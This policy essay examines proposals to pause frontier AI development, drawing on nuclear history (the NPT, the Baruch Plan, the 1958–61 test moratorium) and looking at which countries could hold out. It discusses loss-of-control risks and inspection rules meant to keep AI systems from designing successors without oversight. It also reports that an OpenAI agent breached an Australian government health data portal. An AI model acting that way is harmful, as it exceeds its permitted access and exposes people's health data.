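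The nuclear threshold is less sharp than this suggests. Mark Bell, in one of the studies reviewed in Maddux's forum, finds that British foreign policy changed in 1955, when Britain became able to deliver nuclear weapons, and not with its first test in 1952. Another study, by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, describes how the United States, after failing to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from developing a nuclear capability, made deals with each of them not to test or openly declare it. The historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that Cold War priorities usually came first in these cases, but he also thinks that non-proliferation should not be seen as a yes-or-no matter. Some countries have deliberately stayed within reach of a bomb without building one.

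AI might also have a sharper threshold than Kahn and Horowitz expect. They allow that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects a profound jump in capabilities, from advances it thinks are two to ten years away. If there is a threshold, developers may not see it coming. DAL notes that nobody builds a usable bomb while working on something else, whereas a developer might build a dangerous AI system without realising it was close to doing so.

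Whether AI's value is graded therefore affects how badly a holdout would damage a pause. If every improvement brings a modest advantage, members could tolerate an outsider that was slightly ahead, but they would also have less reason to pause. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, members could not tolerate any outsider, so the argument is least reassuring in the case that most worries supporters of a pause.

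### Using the comparison without copying the treaty

Many researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons don't want to copy the NPT. The works in Hatz's review cover topics from the early history of nuclear technology to domestic safety rules, and they use the comparison in several ways that don't require a close resemblance between the two.

Nuclear history is a source of concepts and warnings for AI researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Ord looked at how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers shouldn't leave safety work until the last moment in the hope that secrecy will protect their lead. Researchers can also cite governments' serious discussions of international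 control of atomic energy when they propose something similarly ambitious for AI.

Hatz included only works that set out to draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record, so it is unsurprising that most found some. Her review also reports that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress how much the two cases differ. Her conclusion is compatible with Kahn and Horowitz's view that the treaty is a poor template. For instance, a warning from nuclear history about holdouts could be sound even if chips are nothing like plutonium.

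### What the critics would do instead

Kahn and Horowitz prefer institutions that manage technologies many people already have, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Governments could use such existing bodies to set standards for AI in each area of use. Klyman and Piliero would focus on how states behave. The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement required each side to warn the other of dangerous manoeuvres, and they suggest that a similar rule could cover AI incidents or the start of large training runs. They also favour the Outer Space Treaty's principle that countries are responsible for what their companies do.

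Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They would pay security experts to find flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids, and would improve the screening of orders for synthetic biology. These defences have a clear advantage when some countries hold out, because they work wherever an attack comes from and don't require any other country's agreement. They also need competent government and a lot of money, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that Washington has a poor record of providing either for this purpose.

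Standards and resilience address accidents and misuse. They offer much less protection against a superintelligent system that its own developers can't control, the danger MIRI's halt is meant to prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that policy should start from that danger. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Of the critics' objections, this is the most direct case against a pause because, if it is right, the danger doesn't justify any pause, whatever its form and whoever joins.

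## The view that an agreement between the United States and China must come first

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the danger justifies a pause. Some of those who think it might focus mainly on the United States and China, whose companies lead in frontier AI. Neither government is likely to stop its own companies while the other's continue. On this view, a third country's refusal to join matters little until the two governments agree, because until then there is no pause to undermine.

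Scher and colleagues' estimates of catch-up times support putting an agreement between the United States and China first, because the time a pause could gain would grow from months to years if China joined. No other country could add that much time by joining while China was still racing.

Domestic politics is another reason to put an agreement with China first. Americans who oppose a slowdown often argue that the United States has to race because it could not be sure China was slowing down too. Choussat and Khoja try to answer this argument in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026). A week before the article appeared, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support work on the tools for an international slowdown, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.

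### The Baruch Plan and mutual vulnerability

In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it offered the Soviet Union a bargain of this kind, the Baruch Plan. The LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan* presents the plan as a close precedent for an AI pause. Leading scientists had warned the president, the United States was a few years ahead, and the Soviet Union blocked the proposal in the Security Council because it feared losing its chance to build its own bomb.

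That fear was reasonable because Moscow would have had to admit inspectors and give up its bomb programme early, while the United States kept its bombs until the new system was working. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

In a 2025 publication for the research organisation RAND, Boudreaux and colleagues argued that the NPT became possible once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. A treaty could then preserve the existing balance without leaving either at the other's mercy, and both could gain from keeping the bomb away from everyone else.

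The United States and China may not be in that position with AI, because the United States is ahead. Voice of America reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. The leader may be just as reluctant to cooperate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) points out that if winning the race could bring a lasting monopoly, the country in front has little reason to accept even monitoring.

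The political scientist James Fearon gives some reason to doubt that a monopoly would be so decisive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he argues that artificial general intelligence would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, a country that lost the AI race could still deter the winner with its nuclear weapons, so it would have less to fear from falling behind. Fearon also expects that such AI could put weapons of mass destruction in more hands and weaken social cohesion.

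Choussat and Khoja rely on dangers of this second sort. Mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism and AI agents acting outside human control would harm both countries whichever one built the system. On their account, the two governments can want a slowdown even if their AI programmes are unequal, as long as they fear the same things.

There is some evidence that shared fear can push the two governments toward cooperation. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that alarm in both capitals over Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. But each government would give up far less by opening a channel than by stopping its largest training runs.

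### Inspectors inside each other's companies

Choussat and Khoja propose whole-lab inspection, in which the United States and China would each send inspectors into the other's frontier AI companies and data centres. The inspectors could examine the hardware and question staff. They would also have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, which would let them see almost everything a company did without being able to operate its systems.

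They argue that this needs no new technology because the companies already collect the information. Most of them record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and keep logs of experiments and the jobs staff run on the chips. A company would mainly have to let inspectors read these records. Inspectors could use AI agents to search the records for possible violations, then investigate those themselves.

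Such close access would allow more precise rules than a cap on training compute. Choussat and Khoja most want to prevent AI systems from designing their own successors with little human involvement, because those successors might soon be too capable for people to oversee. Inspectors would first check whether the jobs using the most compute were research into stronger capabilities. They could also limit how long an AI agent worked unsupervised and stop agents from starting training runs.

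Another possible rule covers post-training, which follows a model's initial, more general training and improves it at particular kinds of work. Inspectors would measure how much post-training had improved a model and could block its release if the gain was too large. Developers could still train models to be safer, or to do narrow work in fields such as medicine. Because the scheme is a slowdown with exceptions, a government may find it easier to accept than MIRI's halt.

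Inspectors at known companies would not see a secret project elsewhere. To find one, Choussat and Khoja propose that the main chipmakers hand over their production and sales records, so that the totals can be compared with the chips at declared sites. Satellite images and electricity use would be a further check. The method depends partly on honest records from China's own chipmakers, and a Chinese government planning a secret project would have good reason to falsify them.

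Choussat and Khoja cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. For more than two decades, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted warheads by hand. But an inspector who reads an AI company's code might learn how to reproduce its best model, while counting warheads reveals very little about how to build them.

Choussat and Khoja reply that rivals can already steal most of these secrets. Employees move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards, foreign governments can bribe or coerce them, and hackers can get in through the network or the hardware supply chain. Their claim is plausible for research ideas and perhaps for models. An American president would still find it politically difficult to invite Chinese inspectors to read secrets that Chinese spies were trying to steal.

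### Three inspections or seven

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks the problem of secrets is harder than that. He begins with the early 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each side would sometimes need to send inspectors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

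Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could live with, not scientific calculations. Inspections were also an opportunity to spy. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

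Daley expects the same difficulty with AI. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare and monitor all training runs above a certain size but may still carry them out. To check a declaration, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The monitor could then work out how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Choussat and Khoja's point about theft doesn't fully answer this, because a rival that has stolen an algorithm may still not know any of this.

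Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. Daley borrows an example from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to distinguish, whereas the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons. A large AI data centre is as visible as a silo, but like the fermenter it can serve commercial and military customers with the same equipment.

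Better monitoring tools may not help. A government that fears spying will hand over less data, so its rival will be less sure that it is complying. The rival's politicians then demand more access, which makes the first government fear spying even more. AI makes this worse, because a system that is good at finding a hidden training run in a mass of records is also good at extracting secrets from them.

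Opponents can exploit any remaining uncertainty. In the test-ban debate, they pointed out that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents chose those most favourable to a cheater. In an AI debate, someone will always be able to describe a training run that inspectors might miss.

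Daley proposes the modest remedies of letting the inspected country check exactly what information has left its sites and having both countries test the monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden. An international group of scientists spent two decades on similar preparatory work for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley also thinks inspectors must detect a forbidden training run while it is in progress, because afterwards the developer can copy the model. Whole-lab inspection would probably detect a run quickly, since the inspectors would already be on site, but it would expose far more information than Daley's monitoring.

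### Fears of cheating and of a trap

A harsher objection is that China would sign an agreement and ignore it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that American courts would hold American companies to the agreement while the Communist Party made sure Chinese companies escaped it. They add that China would gain from slowing everyone else down because it is behind. In NPT terms, they expect China to be a cheater rather than a holdout.

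Their historical evidence is Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and what they call an extremely poor Soviet record on arms control. The German case supports a slightly different conclusion from theirs. As they acknowledge, other governments knew about the violations but lacked the will to respond, so better inspections would not have solved the problem.

In China's case, they cite trade agreements whose benefits it accepted while avoiding the obligations. According to the Los Angeles Times, American officials now believe that China's entry into the World Trade Organization and an Obama-era negotiation on cybersecurity put American companies at a disadvantage.

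Dodge and Hochberg also point to alleged diversion of restricted Nvidia chips and to Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. (They say Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing these examples.) The examples are good evidence that controls can be evaded, but weaker evidence of whether Beijing keeps its promises, because the buyers were getting around American rules that China had never accepted.

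Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". At talks in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to four people who attended.

American conduct gives Beijing some reason to think this way. On 16 November 2026, three days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet, Washington announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Dodge and Hochberg themselves recommend that the United States deny AI capability to China as broadly as possible while going as fast as it can. A Chinese official who read their article would have little reason to believe an American proposal for limits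 was sincere.

Despite these suspicions, the two governments agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Neither had to give up a capability it was building for commercial use or let inspectors in, so the accord shows that they can agree on a shared danger, but not whether they would accept a limit that required more of them.

### The dialogue that began in September 2026

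The two governments are talking again. The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that they held the first round of a new AI dialogue in the United States in September 2026, with Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presiding. After the Trump–Xi summit that month, the White House announced that the two countries would continue the dialogue, meeting again by November, and set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was not clear what kind of incident would count.

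Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel to work, both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, suggested in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the November talks should also settle how quickly a country must report and what should happen if it doesn't.

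Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control, but the scope and operation of the incident mechanism remained unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. When NBC asked what minimal guardrails would mean, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

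Bessent went further in a television interview, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this.

UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed a separate event, the next round of the dialogue itself, for 27 November. It is unconfirmed whether that round took place or what it produced. The known results of the autumn are therefore a commitment to talk, an unfinished warning channel and some undefined guardrails, none of which limits how either country develops AI. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

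### What an agreement between two countries leaves unsolved

Even a successful agreement would leave third countries free to make their own choices. Whole-lab inspectors would work in American and Chinese companies, so they could not inspect a developer elsewhere. Chip sales records might show that such a developer had bought many chips, but not what it was doing with them.

Daley treats his two-country agreement as a simplification for this reason. A real agreement would need help from other states that host chips and cloud services, because a developer could split a training run between several countries. The American restrictions of 16 November address a related problem, the use of data centres abroad by Chinese companies. If the United States and China inspected only each other's territory, data centres in other countries would be an obvious place for either country's companies to continue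 forbidden work.

The nuclear record also suggests that limiting two rivals and restraining everyone else are separate tasks. A brief from the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, distinguishes the superpowers' agreements to limit their own arms from their efforts to stop particular states from getting the bomb, and from the wider system of rules and incentives that encouraged other states to do without it. A US–China pause would be equivalent only to the arms limits. Washington and Beijing would still have to agree on how to treat outsiders, including each other's friends.

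They may find that difficult, because each has reasons to help other countries with AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing is courting much of the world with open-source AI. Those models would give an outsider a better starting point during a pause.

A bilateral deal can also miss the interests of third countries. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, yet the new incident channel connects only Washington and Beijing. Yuyuan Tantian's proposals for the dialogue include hearing from more countries, but not a way to bring them into a pause. If the estimate by Scher and colleagues is roughly right, the two governments would have a couple of years to find a way to do that before the next competitor caught up.

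## Who could stay outside: China, the Gulf states, the United States and others

During those years Washington and Beijing would have to win over only the other countries able to train a frontier model, and there are few of them. Companies in the United States and China now train nearly all the models at or near the frontier. The nuclear list was longer, with about a dozen states to worry about in 1963. Four had already tested a bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France), and the Defense Department named eight others as likely to acquire nuclear weapons within ten years.

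The AI list could grow faster, though. India and Sweden could not buy bomb material, so they needed reactors and a way to extract plutonium from spent fuel. A rich country can order finished AI chips if someone will sell them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, according to figures Finke uses.

### Few countries can reach the frontier, but many could pass a low cap

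The number of possible holdouts depends on where a pause sets its limit. Under the 10²⁴ FLOP cap proposed by Scher and colleagues, there would be many, since a hundred H100 chips could exceed it within months. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) exceeded that amount in 2023, when the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B on chips rented from Amazon. The model has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A country that did the same today would break the limit while remaining far from the frontier.

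If a cap were set close to today's frontier, perhaps only two countries could exceed it immediately. Everyone else could keep building up to that level, which Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

The United States and China also lead in computing power, according to the available figures. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch had catalogued, and China about 15 percent. The catalogue covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, so these shares are rough, and they are now well over a year old. Wu Xinbo, who heads the international studies institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, said in September 2026 that the two countries had nine-tenths of the world's AI capability, according to UDN's *陸學者：美欲AI對話 拖延中國發展*. That matches their combined share in Epoch's estimate, but Wu offered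 no measurement.

Shares like these describe where chips are, but their users may be elsewhere. American companies own data centres in many countries. Chinese companies use data centres abroad, a practice that Washington tried to stop with its November restrictions.

The leading developers are few as well. In the United States they are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and in China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Some of the Chinese companies may depend on American models. *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*, an article in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, reports that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "distilling" American models on an industrial scale, which means training their own models on the answers of better ones. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the accusation had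 no basis in fact or law and that AI companies everywhere use the technique. If the agencies are right, an American halt would slow some Chinese developers too, because they would have no better models to learn from.

Many more countries can run a strong model than can train one. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, handled 115 trillion tokens in the week to 6 September. Chinese models accounted for 56.7 trillion of them, and OhmyNews notes that they had led American models for 19 weeks in a row. These figures measure popularity among OpenRouter's customers, not how many countries could train a successor.

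A country that downloads an open-weight model can keep using it through a pause, and can modify it with far less computing power than the original training took. That could be dangerous if the model was already good at hacking, for example. But the country could not develop the next generation by itself, so the candidates below are those that might train new models or help others train them.

### China

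China has the engineers, electricity and money to carry on without anyone's help, but its supply of chips is doubtful. Huawei designs AI processors and another Chinese company, SMIC, manufactures them. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so SMIC has to print circuits with older equipment, which takes more steps and spoils more chips.

Chinese officials present this as a problem they are solving. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that Beijing had responded to the Biden and Trump administrations' export restrictions on key chips by developing its own chips, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Russian outlet The Insider. Li Yan, a director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank, argued in the business outlet Yicai in October that technology blockades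 can delay the spread of AI in places but can't stop it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects much more from the controls. *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*, in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, reports that he thinks strict controls could widen the American lead considerably within three to five years. Li and Amodei could both be right, since China may keep advancing even as it falls further behind. That progress matters for a pause because even a slower competitor would eventually catch a leader that had stopped.

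China's public statements neither accept nor reject a pause. The clearest test came in September, after Amodei published an essay urging developers to slow down so that safety research could keep up. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also urged Washington to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to Chinese buyers and to act against smuggling. Chinese readers therefore saw a proposal for restraint and a proposal to hold China back in the same essay.

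Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, replied on 14 September that spreading fear and confrontation would disrupt global governance of AI and benefit nobody. Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* notes that he did not comment directly on the idea of slowing down. Lianhe Zaobao reports that the ministry added the next day that a few countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution alone, and called for "true multilateralism". Two weeks later, after the summit in Washington, Guo welcomed dialogue with the United States and said the United Nations should have a central role, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

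Under this position, Beijing could join a pause negotiated through the UN without contradicting itself, though a UN agreement might take many years. It could also stay out of almost any pause that began with fewer countries, on the grounds that the group was too small.

Supporters of a pause prefer to quote Chinese leaders on losing control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects such statements, including a warning from Xi at a 2026 forum that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In June, Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian that the consequences could be severe if governance did not keep up with the technology, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The concern seems real, but the remedies are ordinary. In the passage MIRI quotes, Xi asks for laws, monitoring, early warning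 and emergency response, but not for a limit on what developers may build.

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has come closer to that. He told People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that it would be better to slow down a little and lay a solid foundation for safety than to rush for quick results. He also wanted an efficient international body that could carry out its decisions. Huanqiu (2026) carried the interview in Chinese, and China Daily published an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that the views were not necessarily its own. The party's main newspaper would probably not have printed the interview if the subject were forbidden, but Zeng is a scientist and was not announcing policy.

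The security side of the government is warier. Chen's September article listed threats from AI to Communist Party rule, infrastructure, sensitive data and the military balance, and named two American models. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, read it as a red line drawn before the talks with Washington, meaning that Beijing would not compromise on control of data or the security of the regime, according to UDN's *紐時：中國情報首長示警AI威脅中共執政 川習會前設談判紅線*. Inspectors who read company messages and code, as Choussat and Khoja propose, would cross the red line on control of data.

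Chinese specialists often speak of AI in terms of arms control, which is encouraging up to a point. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* says that China includes AI in its arms control framework, while the United States worries that restraints could hold back its technology. *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* (2024) concerns nuclear weapons rather than AI. In it, Liu, an arms control specialist at CICIR, writes that if Moscow and Washington could set up a framework during the Cold War, China and the United States should be able to do so now. But China has far fewer warheads than the United States and has long refused to accept numerical limits.

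An October Global Times commentary, *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, shows the same reluctance. The state-run newspaper accepts that rivals can agree to reciprocal constraints, but says China "will not relinquish its right to develop advanced technologies" and that talk of arms control could disguise one-sided limits. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University made a more moderate version of the point to Lianhe Zaobao. He said controls on chips and distillation can be justified on security grounds, but become competition policy once they are judged by whether they slow China down. He would begin with narrow risks that both countries fear and can verify.

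China would therefore probably refuse a pause, but its answer would depend on the terms. It would almost certainly reject one that kept the chip controls in place and preserved an American lead, and nobody has yet offered it a pause without those terms.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The two Gulf states have cheap energy and plenty of capital and are eager to host data centres, but they make no advanced chips. In May 2025 Trump announced agreements with both to build frontier AI data centres there. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that this could place some of America's important strategic assets in a volatile region.

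In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised chip exports to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. Each could receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. With that many chips, either company could probably reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a month or less.

Owning the chips would not make either country a frontier developer, because it would also need people who know how to train the models. If an American cloud company operates the site, the host government might seize the building but lack enough people who could use it. Seizure is a more serious possibility if the operator is a local company that has spent a few years training its own models. Brookings lists the operator, the type of work and the host's alignment with American aims among the factors that determine a site's risk.

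Brookings argues that host governments would also gain influence over American decisions if American companies came to rely on Gulf data centres, and that this influence would be hard to undo. An American president might then hesitate to punish a host that refused to join a pause. But large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. Iranian drones hit three Amazon facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, causing structural damage and cutting power. A Gulf government planning to defy both great powers would have to rely on data centres within reach of Iran, which is much weaker than either power.

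The UAE accepted a bargain quite similar to the one a chip coalition would offer. In its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, the two routes to bomb material. In return it gained access to American nuclear technology and fuel, and it then built four power reactors at Barakah with a South Korean company as the main contractor. The agreement lets the UAE seek new terms if the United States gives better ones to another non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. Saudi Arabia resisted making the same promise for years.

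An AI version would let the UAE run data centres and sell AI services if it gave up training above a set limit. This would be harder to enforce than the nuclear agreement. A power reactor can't enrich uranium, so the UAE would have to build a separate, conspicuous plant to break its promise, but a data centre that answers customers' questions can use the same chips to train a model. Power reactors also need fresh fuel every year or two, which gives the supplier continuing leverage over the customer. Chips need no fuel, so after a breach the UAE could keep using the ones it had until they wore out, unless the seller had built in a way to switch them off.

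Still, the 2009 agreement is evidence that a rich country with no immediate rival to match will give up a sensitive technology if it gets the useful part in return. The later clause about better terms is also a warning, because it shows that the UAE's restraint depended partly on its neighbours getting no better deal. One generous chip contract with Saudi Arabia could lead the UAE to reconsider any limits on AI it had accepted.

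### The United States

MIRI's coalition and the plan for a US–China agreement both give the United States a founding role. But judging by what its government said in September 2026, the United States would be the first holdout.

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" who raise scenarios that will not happen. Asked whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, he said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to Reuters as relayed by Chen (2026) in the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there could be no moratorium without losing the country's edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted the companies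 held accountable but also thought it important to stay ahead. Qi (2026) reports both remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Trump has summarized the reasoning as "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

These are objections to stopping while China continues, and a mutual pause would answer some of them. Trump agreed to the dialogue with Beijing less than two weeks after making his remarks. But a government that wants "staying ahead" rather than just "not falling behind" would lose something even if China stopped at the same moment, because its lead would stop growing.

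Even the American case for slowing down is conditional. OhmyNews reports that Amodei thinks the United States can slow down only by as much as it leads China, a lead Finke puts at about seven months. If it slows by more, he expects projects linked to the Communist Party to move ahead. The Chinese experts quoted by Qi conclude that Americans for and against a slowdown both want to contain China. That is an understandable reading of Amodei's essay, but it is unfair to people such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who backed a slower pace without endorsing the measures against China.

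The United States has stayed outside a nuclear agreement before. It signed the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. A treaty on AI would need the same two-thirds majority in the Senate, so a president who came to support it could not bring the country in alone.

The United States would also be the hardest holdout to cut off from chips. It depends on suppliers in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, but those three governments rely on Washington for their security and their companies use American components and software, so a chip embargo against the United States is very hard to imagine.

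### France and other middle powers

Mistral, a French company, is probably the strongest independent AI developer in Europe, but it trains its models on Nvidia's chips. France built its own bomb partly to avoid depending on Washington. Doing the same with AI would take many years, because France would first need a chip industry. Britain is home to much of Google DeepMind's research, but the parent company is American. Canada, Japan, India and others have capable researchers and some computing power, but they would also be short of chips.

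Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands do not train frontier models, but any of them could ruin a pause by selling chips or chipmaking equipment to someone who does. Forecasters in the 1960s looked for countries that might build a bomb, but a forecast of AI holdouts would also have to include suppliers that have no wish to build frontier models.

Finke thinks all states able to house frontier development would probably sign eventually, because members would regard the danger as global and put pressure on the rest. He assumes some holdouts only to test whether his proposal could survive them. His expectation is plausible for middle powers that buy their chips from members, but much less so if either of the two leaders is missing.

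### Who could continue alone

| Candidate | Could it continue alone? | Evidence that would change this |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, while its Asian and Dutch suppliers keep selling | Those suppliers join a pause and refuse American orders |
| China | Yes, but more slowly | A frontier model trained only on Chinese-made chips would show full independence; heavy use of smuggled or rented chips would show the opposite |
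| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Only until their imported chips wear out | A second supplier, or a local team that trains a model near the frontier |
| France and other middle powers | No | A large stock of chips already in local hands, or a new source of them |

Whether the Gulf states could stay outside a pause depends partly on China, which would most likely be their second supplier once its factories made more AI chips than its own companies needed. For now, Chinese developers want more American chips than they can get, so China has few good chips of its own to spare. Regular, large exports of Huawei's chips to the Gulf would be an early sign that this had changed, and that a pause without China could no longer be relied on to control anyone else.

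## How France and China stayed outside nuclear agreements and then joined

China and France refused the main nuclear agreements in the 1960s, built hydrogen bombs, and joined the NPT only in 1992. This is the closest historical case to a capable government refusing an AI pause.

The NPT let the leading powers keep and improve their weapons, whereas under a pause the leading AI developers would have to stop work they were already doing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did something similar from 1958 to 1961, when they stopped testing nuclear weapons. A weapons programme needs tests to prove new designs, roughly as an AI company needs large training runs to produce better models. The three governments kept the bombs they already had, just as developers could keep their existing models under most proposals for a pause.

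### The testing moratorium of 1958–1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. This put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The United States and Britain kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed that autumn. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, describes "many hurried tests" before the moratorium took hold. An AI pause announced in advance could set off a similar rush to finish large training runs.

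Talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. The Soviet Union exploded two more small devices on 1 and 3 November. President Eisenhower said this freed the United States from its promise, but that he would keep it "for the time being". *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) found no public evidence of further Soviet tests until 1961.

The three governments had made separate promises without signing a treaty. Time's 1958 report *The Atom* noted that the United States had stopped testing mainly on good faith, without any provision for inspection, something it had said a year earlier it would never do.

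France was not part of the talks. It was close to finishing its first bomb, and a permanent halt to testing would have left it without a tested weapon while three other countries had large stocks. The treaty the Soviet Union proposed in Geneva would have committed the three powers to promoting the same halt among all other states. Jacobson and Stein point out that this meant France and China first.

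France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960. The French atomic energy commission, CEA (2026), counts four atmospheric tests there by the end of 1961. The moratorium lasted about eighteen months after the first of these, until the Soviet Union began its largest test series up to then on 1 September 1961.

### Whether France caused the collapse

Moscow had left itself room to blame France. In August 1959 it promised not to resume nuclear tests unless "the Western Powers" did, according to *Atom Tests*, a news agency report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. France was a Western power, but it had not yet tested a nuclear weapon, so its first test would not strictly have been a resumption.

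The Soviet Union used this argument inconsistently. When France carried out its fourth test in April 1961, Moscow Radio called it a blow to the talks, but the Soviet delegate in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, did not mention it. Observers quoted in The Press' *A-Test by France* (1961) thought Moscow was holding back because the French Communist Party was supporting President de Gaulle in the Algerian crisis. But on 15 May Tsarapkin threatened that the Soviet Union would leave the talks and resume testing if France or any other NATO country tested again, according to The Press' *Test Ban Talks* (1961). He also claimed that Britain and the United States were helping France and benefiting from its results, which both countries denied.

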